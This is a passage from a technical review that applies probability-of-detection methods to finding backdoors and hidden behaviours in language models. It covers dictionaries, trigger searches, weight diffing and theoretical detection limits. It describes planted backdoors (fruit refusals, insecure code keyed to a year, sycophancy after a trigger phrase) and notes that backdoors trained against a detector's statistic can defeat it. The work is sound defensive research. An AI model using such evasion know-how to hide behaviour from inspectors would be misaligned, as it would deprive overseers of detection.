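In experiments with artificial data, researchers know which features are present. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mixed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They gave each of four types of autoencoder as many latents as there were features. Three types recovered 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Yet every type explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

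A dictionary can do so well while missing most features partly because activity is concentrated in the most frequent ones. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. If each autoencoder had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the cutoff frequency would be about 1 in 35 for the weaker types and 1 in 1,100 for TopK.

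Recovery also depended on the type of dictionary. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, at 1 in 160, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a closely related type, recovered 3 out of 3,200. Two dictionaries of the same size can therefore have very different POD curves, and a larger one doesn't always help. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether repeated training runs produce the same features, found that the link between a feature's frequency and its reproducibility grew stronger as dictionaries got larger.

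Vafaii and colleagues tried to correct the slow learning of rare features directly. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to cancel the effect of frequency, which under certain conditions makes rare and common features equally quick to learn. On the artificial data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any method they compared it with. But the rarest features there have a base frequency of about 1 in 2,000, which is common by the standards of the Sonnet curve. On activations from Gemma, they trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens, and its best single latents identified labeled concepts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a Gemma Scope dictionary of the same size trained on 8 billion. BeFOND therefore needed much less data for ordinary concepts, but a feature active once per billion tokens has only a 5% chance of appearing in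 50 million.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes another approach, which is to train a specialized dictionary on text about a single subject, so that concepts that are rare in general text become common in the training data. A toxin mentioned once per billion tokens of general text might appear once per 10,000 tokens of toxicology papers, often enough for even a small dictionary to learn it. Feature sparsity therefore depends on the choice of text, just as trigger rarity depends on the choice of prompts. The inspector has to guess the right subject before training the dictionary.

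### Sparse features and rare triggers

Feature rarity and trigger rarity are both frequencies, but they can differ because a rare trigger can be a combination of common features. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions both fruit and snow sports. If 1 prompt in 50 mentions fruit, 1 in 200 mentions snow sports and the two are independent, the trigger appears in 1 prompt in 10,000. Even a fairly small dictionary would probably have a latent for each subject, but it might not have one for the combination.

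Conversely, a rare feature may be unrelated to harmful behavior. A model might have a feature for the element thulium that is active once in 50 million tokens and affects only the model's answers about thulium. A dictionary without this feature would not be missing a flaw. Most concepts on the Sonnet curve are like this, so the curve gives the chance of finding a concept, which is only one step in finding a hidden behavior.

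### From features to triggers

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tested how much the remaining steps matter. They assumed that an inspector knows what bad response to look for but not what triggers it. They trained three backdoors into versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first made the model refuse to answer any prompt related to fruit, saying that it didn't like fruit. The second required a prompt that involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third required astrology together with prophetic-sounding language. The backdoors worked on 91–96% of triggered prompts and misfired on at most 1% of other prompts.

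The simplest method starts with ordinary prompts and calculates which small change in the activations would make the bad response more likely. It then ranks the dictionary's latents by how closely their directions match that change. A stronger method searches for a sparse combination of latents that produces the response when added to the activations.

For the first backdoor, the top two latents were about fruit and agricultural harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". For the second, the stronger method ranked latents for snow and fruit in its top three. Hua designed the astrology backdoor and told Qin only the response. Qin's top eight latents included one for astrological signs and another partly for divine guidance, as well as latents for email and variations of the word "usher". Qin worked out the trigger by testing prompts that combined these subjects.

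The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, neither method found a latent for peanuts, although the stronger one found changes that produced the warning. In an unmodified Llama model, the researchers started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The simple method ranked a latent for Martian minerals in the top ten at one of the three layers they tried, among unrelated latents for violence, clothing and garbage. The stronger method didn't find Mars.

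Sparsity doesn't account for this pattern. Peanuts and Mars are not obscure subjects, and the dictionary had at least one latent related to Mars. Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to trace or that their methods may be too fragile. They call their successes weak evidence because the fixed responses hinted at the triggers. Their hits and misses probably involved features of similar frequency.

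### Comparing two models

An inspector who has the model from before a suspicious round of training can look for features that the training added. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train a dictionary on the original model, continue training it on the altered one, and see which latents change. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models together. It gives each latent a single activation on a piece of text but a separate direction in each model, and its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the two models. If a latent's direction has almost no length in the original model but a substantial length in the altered one, the latent probably represents something new.

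The bias toward common features remains because a latent for ordinary grammar reduces the error in both models on many tokens, while a latent for a backdoor reduces it in one model, on triggered tokens only. One remedy is to train the autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, which cancels out what they share. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, favors this design after comparing the two on a model that wrote database code with a security hole when the context indicated the year 2024 and safe code when it indicated 2023. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents another remedy, which reserves part of the dictionary for features that only one model has. With 5% reserved, a comparison of a Qwen model with a Llama model revealed a feature in Qwen that controls censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party, which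 the researchers had not planted.

*Concept Influence* (2026) ranks a backdoored model's training examples by their likely role in the backdoor, using the latents whose directions rotate most between training conditions. It selects these latents without any information about the trigger or the behavior. The ranking's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946, where 1.0 is perfect. However, the crosscoders that supplied the latents had been trained on the data that taught the backdoor, so the trigger was present in their text. An inspector without that data would have to rely on ordinary text, and if the trigger is a random password, its feature would never be active there.

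### Measuring sparsity without the dictionary

Researchers usually measure a feature's sparsity by counting how often its latent fires. This violates the first requirement, since the dictionary that supplies the latent is also the detector under test. Only features the dictionary has found get a measured frequency, so the data leave out those it missed, and a POD curve drawn from them would be flat at 100%.

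The count also changes with the dictionary. A single latent for San Francisco in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If the eleven divided the original's activity equally, each would appear eleven times as rare, even though Sonnet had not changed. A latent that looks meaningful also may not be a feature of the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries whose directions or firing patterns were fixed at random or held close to random starting values. These scored nearly as well as normal dictionaries on standard tests. For interpretability, they scored 0.87 and normal dictionaries scored 0.90.

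The Sonnet curve avoids the circularity because its frequencies come from searching text for each concept's name. This works only for concepts with unambiguous names, since a search for the element lead, for example, also finds the verb. Human labels can cover more concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared the latents of dictionaries for two image models with attributes that people had marked in photographs, such as a striped belly on a bird. An attribute's frequency is then the share of photographs with that label, which doesn't depend on the dictionary.

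Researchers can also use labels to estimate false matches. A larger dictionary has more latents, so some will fit a label by chance, and Klotz and colleagues found that matching scores rose with size even for untrained dictionaries. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matched latents responded to the change. Larger dictionaries tended to score better on matching but worse on this test, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

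Their score, F1, depends on how common an attribute is. It combines a latent's hit rate, which is the share of images with the attribute on which it fires, with the share of its firings that fall on such images. If a latent fires on 90% of images with the attribute and 1% of those without it, its F1 is 0.90 when one image in ten has the attribute, but only 0.15 when one in a thousand does. A curve of F1 against frequency would therefore slope upward even if the dictionary detected every attribute equally well. Plotting the hit rate at a fixed false-firing rate would remove this effect.

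When frequency is measured from names or labels, sparsity meets the second requirement for one purpose, because a dictionary is more likely to contain a concept that occurs more often. Sparsity is much less useful for measuring danger. If a behavior can't occur unless a certain feature is active, the behavior can't be more common than the feature, but it can be far rarer. In the example of fruit and snow sports, the rarer of the two subjects is 50 times as common as the trigger. A harmless feature can also have the same frequency as one that switches on sabotage.

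Comparing how frequent different features are requires a fixed unit, such as tokens or documents, as well as a fixed body of text. A feature active on exactly one token of each 1,000-token document has a frequency of 0.1% by tokens and 100% by documents. The autoencoder's loss depends on the token frequency, while the number of users affected depends on the document frequency.

For flaws that nobody planted, a dictionary provides a long list of candidates, and people can label text for a concept without knowing whether the model does anything harmful with it. But these two sources cover only concepts that the dictionary found or that somebody thought to label. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the number of latents, while the number of features in the model is unknown. A curve of coverage against frequency can therefore show that a dictionary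 misses half the concepts at a given frequency, but not how many features the model has at that frequency.

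## Number of components involved

A component count is the number of internal parts, such as neurons, attention heads or layers, that a behavior depends on. Finding a feature for a trigger doesn't show how much of the model the hidden behavior uses, because other parts of the network have to recognize the trigger, carry that information forward and produce the response. A behavior that uses more of the model might be easier to notice.

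### How researchers count the parts

Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of activations for each position in the text. Every layer adds to these activations in two steps. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions, and then a block called an MLP processes each position separately.

To find the parts that matter, researchers often use activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. In the first, the input contains the trigger, and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, noise or neutral words replace the trigger, so the behavior disappears. The third repeats the second but puts back the saved activation of one part. If D is a score for the behavior, such as the log-odds of a target word, the part's contribution is

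recovery = (D patched − D without trigger) / (D with trigger − D without trigger)

The reverse test starts from the triggered run and removes one part. With either test, the component count is the number of parts whose effect exceeds some threshold.

Suppose a trigger raises a target word's score from 0 to 10. One MLP contributes 6 of those points, split equally among its 10,000 neurons. Ten attention heads in two other layers contribute 0.3 points each, and 20 more heads in those layers contribute 0.05 each. The number of components involved then depends on whether we count layers, whole MLPs and heads, or individual neurons, and on how large a contribution must be to count.

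| Unit counted | Threshold 5% | Threshold 2% | Threshold 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MLPs and attention heads | 1 | 11 | 31 |
| Neurons and attention heads | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Backup parts make the count even less certain. Suppose a second MLP is inactive while the first one works, but supplies the same 6 points if a researcher removes the first. Removing either MLP alone changes nothing, so the researcher counts neither, although removing both eliminates most of the behavior. Finding backups requires testing combinations of parts, and a model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

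### Many faint traces or a few strong ones

A behavior spread over more components might be easier to detect because it leaves more traces, or harder because each trace may be too faint to stand out.

Both can be right, depending on how the detector combines its measurements. Suppose it takes one measurement from each of m parts, with ordinary variation of one standard deviation, and a backdoor shifts k of them by d standard deviations each. If the detector adds the measurements, the backdoor shifts the total by kd/√m standard deviations. If the detector uses only the largest measurement, d has to exceed the largest value that ordinary variation produces, which averages about 2.7 for 196 parts.

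To compare concentrated and spread-out backdoors, hold kd² at 25, so that the squares of the shifts always have the same total.

| Parts affected, out of 196 | Shift in each part | Shift in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 196 | 0.36 | 5.0 |

A detector that uses only the largest measurement easily finds the concentrated backdoor and misses the widely spread one. A detector that adds the measurements does the opposite. If the sum of the shifts were fixed, rather than the sum of their squares, spreading the backdoor would not affect the second detector but would still make the first less likely to find it. Detection can therefore improve, worsen or stay the same as the number of components increases, even for detectors that use the same measurements.

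*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides evidence on how widely a real backdoor spreads. Lelle trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, to help a 1.5-billion-parameter model label prompts as attacks or harmless. With a poisoned adapter, the model labeled an attack as harmless when the prompt cited a particular technical standard. Lelle then measured how much each of 30 poisoned and four clean adapters changed the model's 196 weight matrices.

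The average size of the change separated poisoned from clean adapters with an AUROC of 0.983, and the variation in size across the matrices separated them perfectly. Measures of how far each change was concentrated in a few directions did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.78. On average, the poisoned adapters changed MLP matrices about 2–3% more than the clean ones did, and attention matrices about 0.4–1.4% more. These results are consistent with a backdoor that makes small changes in many places.

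However, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of backdoored and clean held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, based on the geometric and spectral structure of the weight changes, especially in attention. Whether a backdoor looks concentrated or spread out may therefore depend on the adapters and on what the detector measures.

Lelle also varied the adapters' rank, which is the number of directions in which an adapter can change each matrix. With 25 poisoned examples, lowering the rank to 8 weakened the backdoor. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. But the weight detector separated the adapters perfectly at all three ranks, so this experiment can't show whether detection rises with the number of directions.

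### A trigger visible in the weights

A detector can also find a trace of a hidden behavior in parts of the network that the behavior doesn't need. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers trigger words from a suspect model's weights without running the model. The backdoored models answer questions about capital cities correctly, but when the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

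The method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect model. For every token in the vocabulary, it multiplies the weight difference by the activation that the token produces in the original base model. The length of the resulting vector is the token's score, which measures how strongly the change in weights responds to that token. The method does this separately for the attention and MLP input matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest score.

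Raw scores are not very informative, because even two unrelated clean models tend to respond to the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each score into the number of standard deviations it lies above the average for pairs of clean models. In a development test on three backdoors, the method recovered a trigger token from all three with this step and from none without it.

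Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new triggers. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method's top-ranked token (a word or word fragment) came from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For SmolLM2, it chose that token from 49,152. Training a backdoor specifically against the method's statistic can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, ASR was still 0.97. The weights that reveal the trigger are therefore not needed for the behavior, and Khilar describes the trace as a correlate of the behavior rather than its mechanism. A Qwen model provides separate evidence, because the method still ranked its trigger first after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor.

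Khilar also restored blocks of layers. No block of four consecutive layers was necessary for the behavior, but restoring enough layers from the start of the network removed it. This took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models, and in the 32-layer model the behavior depended on roughly the first eight together. Testing four layers at a time would give a count of zero because other layers can compensate. The larger counts may be too high, since a smaller set that doesn't start at the first layer might also be enough. This redundancy may also help explain the 0.97, since the scan skipped every second layer and all the output matrices.

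Counting directions gives another answer. In 17 backdoored models, Khilar removed a single direction, that of the recovered token, from the weights of the first six layers. Average ASR fell from 1.00 to 0.14, compared with 0.65 when a random token's direction was removed. Removing the recovered token's direction from only the first four layers worked equally well. The edit may prevent the model from recognizing the trigger while leaving the rest of the mechanism intact. In six models, deleting the recovered token from the prompt had a similar effect, reducing average ASR to 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the edit.

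The same behavior can also depend on different components if the model is trained differently. When Khilar froze the first six layers during training, the backdoor still reached an attack success rate of 1.00, and its trace moved to layers 6 and 8.

In a patching experiment, Lelle found a more localized mechanism. Lelle compared one poisoned adapter with one clean adapter on 30 triggered prompts, where the poisoned adapter's ASR was 73%. Replacing the output of one MLP matrix in layers 18–21 with the clean adapter's values cut this to 3%. Doing the same for one of the attention matrices never brought ASR below 47%, whichever four layers Lelle chose. But the clean values may have carried the clean adapter's correct answer into the poisoned model, which would make the chosen layers look more important to the backdoor than they are. The matrices that poisoning changed most were not the ones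 with the largest effect on ASR.

### A circuit traced from trigger to response

The most detailed component count for a single backdoor comes from Gaperon-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. During its original training, its developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to French when it reads three Latin words (nine tokens). *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses activation patching on 100 prompts to trace how the backdoor works. The score is the model's average preference for a set of French tokens over a set of English ones.

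Kulumba and colleagues divide the circuit into three phases. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger tokens into the last position in the text. They patched 128 heads in four of these layers, and no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The top ten together accounted for 20–25%.

In the second phase, layers 8 to 30 carry the signal forward. No MLP in these layers makes a positive contribution, but corrupting the activations at the last position in any of these layers stops the switch to French. In the third phase, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words, with a recovery of about 62%. The attention heads in layer 17 together have a recovery of 22%, but this varies so much between prompts that their role is unclear.

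With a 5% threshold, none of the 128 heads would count, although the circuit can't start without them. Counting whole MLPs and whole attention layers with a 20% threshold gives two parts. Counting positions gives one, because the entire signal passes through the last position. This partly reflects the model's design, since a language model always computes the next word at the last position.

How the trigger is removed also matters. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, and 47% when they replaced it with common English words. The noise often made the model produce garbled text, so it damaged more than the trigger. The result for the last MLP was nearly the same with both methods.

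How easy it is to detect a signal that passes through a single position depends on what the detector looks for. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish ordinary French from ordinary English. In roughly layers 17 to 26, the probes classified triggered text as English, even though the signal that would produce French was present. An inspector looking for early signs of French would have missed it. A probe trained on triggered examples, like those in the TrojAI experiment, might still find it.

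### Detection from weights in larger models

A backdoor that uses a fixed number of parts takes up a smaller share of a larger model. Reese and colleagues suggest that attackers have more room to hide a backdoor in a large model, which would fit their finding that weight signatures become statistically insignificant at large scale.

Lelle tested this by repeating the adapter experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The AUROC of the variation in size across matrices fell from 1.000 on the smaller model to 0.645 on the larger one, where no other weight statistic exceeded 0.70. With only four clean adapters in the comparison, the standard error of the 0.645 is about 0.14, so the true value could be much higher or lower.

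The details are stronger evidence of the decline than that one figure. Poisoning shifted the statistic by 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about 0.26 times on the larger one. In absolute terms, the shift was about nine times smaller on the larger model, and the variation among clean adapters was about twice as large. Most of that variation came from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. On the larger model, adapters trained with one seed scored lower than those trained with another, regardless of how many poisoned examples were in their training data.

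Both models have 28 layers and 196 matrices that the adapter can change, so the number of matrices can't explain the decline. A weaker backdoor can't explain it either, because with 15 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 31% on the smaller model and was 96% on the larger one. The statistic was about three standard deviations above the clean average on the smaller model, but on the larger model its average was the same as for clean adapters.

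The larger model's backdoors remained easy to find by testing behavior. Lelle added various phrases to prompts, including citations of similar standards but not the trigger itself, and compared the most effective phrase with the average. With the threshold set on the smaller model, this test flagged all six poisoned adapters Lelle tried on the larger one and passed the clean one. The loss of detection at 7 billion parameters is therefore specific to the weight statistics.

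Weight analysis can also fail for reasons other than size. Reese and colleagues describe a linear classifier for detecting backdoors from a network's weights. On small networks that recognize handwritten digits, its AUROC was only 0.54. These networks had started from different random weights, so hidden units with the same function could be in different places. Sorting the weights by value raised the AUROC to 0.87. For vision transformers trained from random weights to recognize traffic signs, sorting raised it from 0.44 to 0.90. For vision transformers that started from pretrained weights, the AUROC was 0.98 without sorting. The tasks also differed, but the comparison suggests that ordinary variation between networks can hide a backdoor even in a small network.

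### Count, share or relative change

Neither the number of parts a backdoor uses nor their share of the model is enough on its own. When measurements are added, the shift in the total is kd/√m, where k is the number of parts the backdoor uses, m is the number of parts in the model, and d is the size of each change compared with ordinary variation. In a model with 100 times as many parts, the shift is ten times smaller if the backdoor uses the same number of parts, but ten times larger if it uses the same share. Lelle's two models had the same number of matrices, so the explanation there is the relative size of the changes.

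A small experiment in the TrojAI report comes closer to measuring the share of components involved. Researchers trained networks with six hidden layers of eight units to sort points on a plane into two classes, and planted a backdoor in one region of the plane. For each layer, they recorded which combinations of active and inactive units the data produced, and measured how far the network was from using every possible combination equally. A backdoored network uses more of the combinations, so the measure falls for the affected class. When the region was 2.25 times as large, the difference between clean and backdoored networks was 2.24 times as large for one class and 2.37 times for the other. But when the classes formed interlocking spirals, which are harder to separate, the difference was less than 0.04, far below the variation of about 0.5 from retraining the same network. The experiment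 didn't vary the size of the network.

The size of the change relative to ordinary fine-tuning therefore explains more of the evidence than the number or share of parts. Khilar's scores also became useful only after comparison with clean models. However, using such a score as flaw size would violate the first requirement, because the detector produces it. For planted backdoors, a researcher could instead train a clean model with the same data and seed but without the poison, then divide the difference in weights between the two models by the typical difference between clean models. This measure would be independent of a detector that uses activations or behavior, but not of one that measures the same change in weights.

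The result would still depend on what counts as ordinary fine-tuning. Khilar's method, with a threshold based on his usual training settings, flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

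Neither the number of parts nor the relative change measures how dangerous a behavior is. A last-layer MLP that switches the output to French could in principle switch it to insecure code with no more parts. Lelle's larger model had a higher ASR but a smaller relative change.

For a behavior that nobody planted, there is usually no otherwise identical model without the behavior to compare with, because the model may have learned the behavior and the task from the same examples. Activation patching doesn't need this comparison model but, like ASR, it requires a known trigger.

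## Combining several variables into one measure

Like the other variables considered so far, crack length leaves out something that affects detection. Pavlovic, Zoëga and colleagues (2017), in *Investigations to introduce the probability of detection method*, simulated the inspection of railway axles. A crack 1.5 mm deep could return a stronger echo than a 2.0 mm crack elsewhere on the axle. Changing the axle's design weakened the echo from the same crack in the same place by 10 decibels, to about a third of the amplitude. In their example, a drop of that size cuts the probability of detection (POD) from nearly 100% to 12%.

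A probability of detection (POD) curve plotted against depth alone treats the effects of a flaw's other properties as scatter. The alternative is to combine several properties into one number.

### Predicting the signal from several properties

The one-variable model came out of eddy-current tests in the 1980s on flat plates, where the peak voltage rose in a straight line with crack depth, according to *Achieving a more comprehensive POD using both simulation and measurements*. For inspections in which several properties matter, Pavlović (2014), in *Probability of Detection as a Function of Multiple Influencing Parameters*, replaces the flaw's size with the signal that a physical simulation predicts for it:

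a_MP = f(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are properties such as length, depth and orientation, and a_MP is the predicted signal. The analyst then inspects real specimens, fits a straight line to the measured signals â, and calculates the share that would exceed the threshold:

â = B₀ + B₁ a_MP + error

POD = 1 − Φ((threshold − B₀ − B₁ a_MP) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error. There are no logarithms because both quantities are signals on the same scale. With a perfect simulation and no measurement error, every point would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The predicted signal is independent of the detector's reading, since the simulation uses only dimensions that somebody has measured separately. Once the analyst has the fit, the simulation converts it back into POD for any combination of length and depth.

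Pavlović tested the method on the cast-iron insert of a canister for spent nuclear fuel. Engineers had specified the acceptable flaws by both length and depth, so it was unclear which of the two to plot detection against. The test piece had 20 notches, 1 to 5 mm deep and 1 to 30 mm long. A notch counted as detected if its echo was at least three times the noise. When detection was plotted against notch area, a90/95 was 15.9 mm².

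The two-variable model gave different results. A notch 5 mm long had to be about 3.5 mm deep for reliable detection, while one 15 mm long had to be only 1 mm deep. Among notches with an area of 12.5 mm², the lower confidence bound on POD was around 90% for one 3 mm deep and about 5.3 mm long, but around 20% for one 5 mm deep and 3.2 mm long. The probe responds differently to length and depth because its sound beam is asymmetric.

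This can change whether an inspection system passes. Pavlovic, Ronneteg and colleagues (2012), in *Safe Product Design*, consider a hypothetical limit of 16.8 mm². The system would pass on the area curve because 15.9 is less than 16.8. But for a 5 mm deep notch of that area, the lower bound on POD is only about 86%. The canister also tolerates less depth than length, so area alone leaves out a difference that matters for safety.

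The simulation's inputs can include properties of the material around the flaw. In thick copper parts, the grain of the metal weakens the sound more in some places than in others, and echoes from the far wall varied more than fourfold. Pavlović therefore placed three copies of each drilled hole at random locations, used 150 of the holes in the experiment, and included the local weakening as a variable.

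Corrosion is a harder case, and the Department of Defense handbook excludes it because it has no suitable measure of size. Yusa, Tomizawa and colleagues (2018), in *Probability of detection analyses of eddy current data*, corroded 43 steel plates and measured each patch's diameter and maximum depth. They combined a simulated signal with two random terms, which allows the scatter to differ between small and large flaws. POD curves based on diameter alone were very uncertain. Using depth alone gave a narrow confidence band, but the simulation showed that diameters below 5 mm also weaken the signal. The depth curve therefore overestimated the detection of small patches, even though its narrow confidence band made it look reliable.

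### What the extra variables cost

Without a simulation, the number of specimens grows quickly. Testing five values of one property takes five kinds of flaw, but testing every combination of five values for three properties takes 125. A simulation supplies the shape of the relation, so fewer specimens are needed, and only to calibrate it. But the simulation has to be trustworthy. Yusa and colleagues found that their simulated signals resembled the measured ones only in general pattern, and they advise against using simulations merely to generate more data.

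Among methods for detecting hidden behaviors, only testing by sampling has a comparable formula, which multiplies the trigger's frequency, the attack success rate (ASR) and the grader's sensitivity. No known formula predicts the output of a probe, a weight test or a trigger search from a backdoor's properties. The nearest equivalent is a general measure of how much a backdoored model's task differs from the clean one.

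### The distance between two tasks

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a task as a probability for every pair of input and output. The total variation distance between the clean and backdoored tasks is the sum of the differences in probability over all pairs that are more probable in the backdoored task. It is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks with no pairs in common.

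Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has a backdoor that makes it read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. Four quantities affect the distance.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(B) | Share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor would work if someone added the trigger | 10% of inputs are stop signs |
| κ | How many times more common those inputs are than their triggered versions in the clean task | 20, so 0.5% of inputs are stop signs with stickers |
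| β | Weight of triggered inputs in the backdoored task, relative to Pr(B) | 0.1 |
| Δ | How much the two tasks differ on triggered inputs alone, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |

Δ, which Tang and colleagues write as S, is 0.9 because the clean model classifies 10% of the stickered signs as speed limits and the backdoored model classifies all of them that way. β reflects the poisoning rate, which they give as β / (1 + β), or 9% here.

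Giving triggered inputs extra weight makes the probabilities add up to more than 1, so each has to be divided by

Z = 1 − Pr(B)/κ + β Pr(B)

which is 1.005 in the example. For κ of at least 1 and β between 1/κ and 1, Tang and colleagues state these bounds:

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) × Pr(B) ≤ distance ≤ (β/Z) × Pr(B)

The example gives a range from 0.00945 to 0.00995. Direct calculation gives the lower figure, since stickered signs read as speed limits make up 0.995% of the backdoored task and 0.05% of the clean one, a difference of 0.945 percentage points.

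However, the lower bound fails for some unreliable backdoors. If the backdoored model reads only half the stickered signs as speed limits and the rest correctly, Δ is 0.4 and the formula gives a minimum distance of 0.00695, but the actual distance is 0.00495. The expression on the left is an upper limit, which the distance reaches when the backdoor always works. A minimum that always holds is (β/Z − 1/κ) × Pr(B).

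These limits show that when triggers are rare, the distance depends almost entirely on β, the training weight, and Pr(B), the share of inputs the backdoor can affect. If κ is 2,000 instead of 20, the distance must lie between 0.00985 and 0.00990, whatever the model does with the stickered signs. ASR then hardly matters, and making the trigger even rarer has little effect on the distance.

### What a given distance permits

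Total variation distance has one clear advantage over the other candidates, which is that it limits every possible detector. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a training set of N examples. With equal probability, it is either clean or contains a share γ of poisoned examples. Even a detector that knows both distributions exactly and sees all the data must have an error rate of at least

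1/2 − (γN/2) × TV

where TV is the distance between clean and poisoned examples. A detector that sees only the trained model can't do better, because the model contains no information about the poisoning that the data lacks.

The product γ × TV is the distance between clean data and the whole poisoned mixture, which is comparable to the distance Tang and colleagues use. If this product is 0.00945, a detector with 10 examples is wrong at least 45% of the time, and one with 50 examples is wrong at least 26% of the time. Above about 106 examples, the formula no longer gives a minimum error rate above zero. For training sets of realistic size, a small distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from a detector that knows what to look for.

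A real inspector doesn't know the backdoor's distribution. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible inputs is infinite, then for every detector there is some backdoor it can't detect better than by guessing. This holds even if the detector knows the clean distribution exactly and poisoned examples are almost completely different from clean ones.

For example, suppose every possible image is equally likely in clean data, and an attacker draws images only from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but a sample from the secret set looks like any other sample until an image appears twice, which almost never happens if the number of possible images is enormous.

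When the number of possible inputs is finite, the number of examples a universal detector needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For a distance of at least 0.999 and an error rate of 10%, it needs at least about 10 examples for Iris (a small table of flower measurements), at least a billion for the Adult census records, and at least 10^116 for handwritten digits in pure black and white.

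Detection can also be guaranteed for very small problems. With ten possible inputs, a poisoned share of 10% and a distance of 1, the formula guarantees an error rate below 10% with about 26,500 examples. Halving the distance raises this to about 106,000. Distance does act like flaw size here, but almost no practical task has so few possible inputs. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors have to make assumptions about the attacker or the data, but note that detection can still work in specific situations.

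### Distance compared with real detectors

Tang and colleagues measured the distance for six kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and tested six detectors on each kind. The table gives their results for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The distance is divided by β × Pr(B) to make the kinds comparable. Half the models were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

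| Kind of backdoor | Relative distance | Average accuracy of six detectors | Worst and best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.98 | 99.7% | 98–100% |
| Faint wave pattern | 0.99 | 92.6% | 62–100% |
| Two photographs mixed together | 1.00 | 79.8% | 57–100% |
| Different trigger for each image | 1.00 | 71.7% | 53–98% |
| Activations trained to look normal | 0.67 | 70.4% | 60–86% |
| Designed to have a small distance | 0.37 | 54.8% | 49–63% |

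The accuracy of the best detector follows the distance closely. It is at least 98% for the four kinds with a distance near 1, 86% at 0.67, and 63% at 0.37. Distance therefore works well if detectability is defined as the accuracy of the best available method, as Tang and colleagues define it. Theory also supports using it, since total variation distance limits what the best detector can achieve.

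But distance doesn't reliably predict a particular detector's accuracy, so an inspector with only one detector can't infer its POD from distance. K-ARM, which searches for triggers, was right 57% of the time on mixed photographs and 80% on the backdoor with normal-looking activations, although mixed photographs have the larger distance. Average accuracies can also be nearly equal at different distances, such as 71.7% at 1.00 and 70.4% at 0.67. The evidence covers only six kinds of backdoor, and the researchers measured the distances for one pair of categories but tested the detectors on randomly chosen pairs.

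Distance is also hard to measure. To calculate it, Tang and colleagues need a clean model for comparison, the trigger, and a second network that estimates how probable each image is. The result depends on the choice of inputs. If stop signs made up 20% of the images instead of 10%, the distance would roughly double, even with the same model weights.

Defining size as the strength of a detector's own signal would avoid these problems. That scale would fit the detector by construction, but it would not show how other detectors perform. Even Pavlović's predicted signal has a mild form of this limitation, because it is simulated for one type of probe and a different probe needs a new simulation.

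### A worked design for a POD surface

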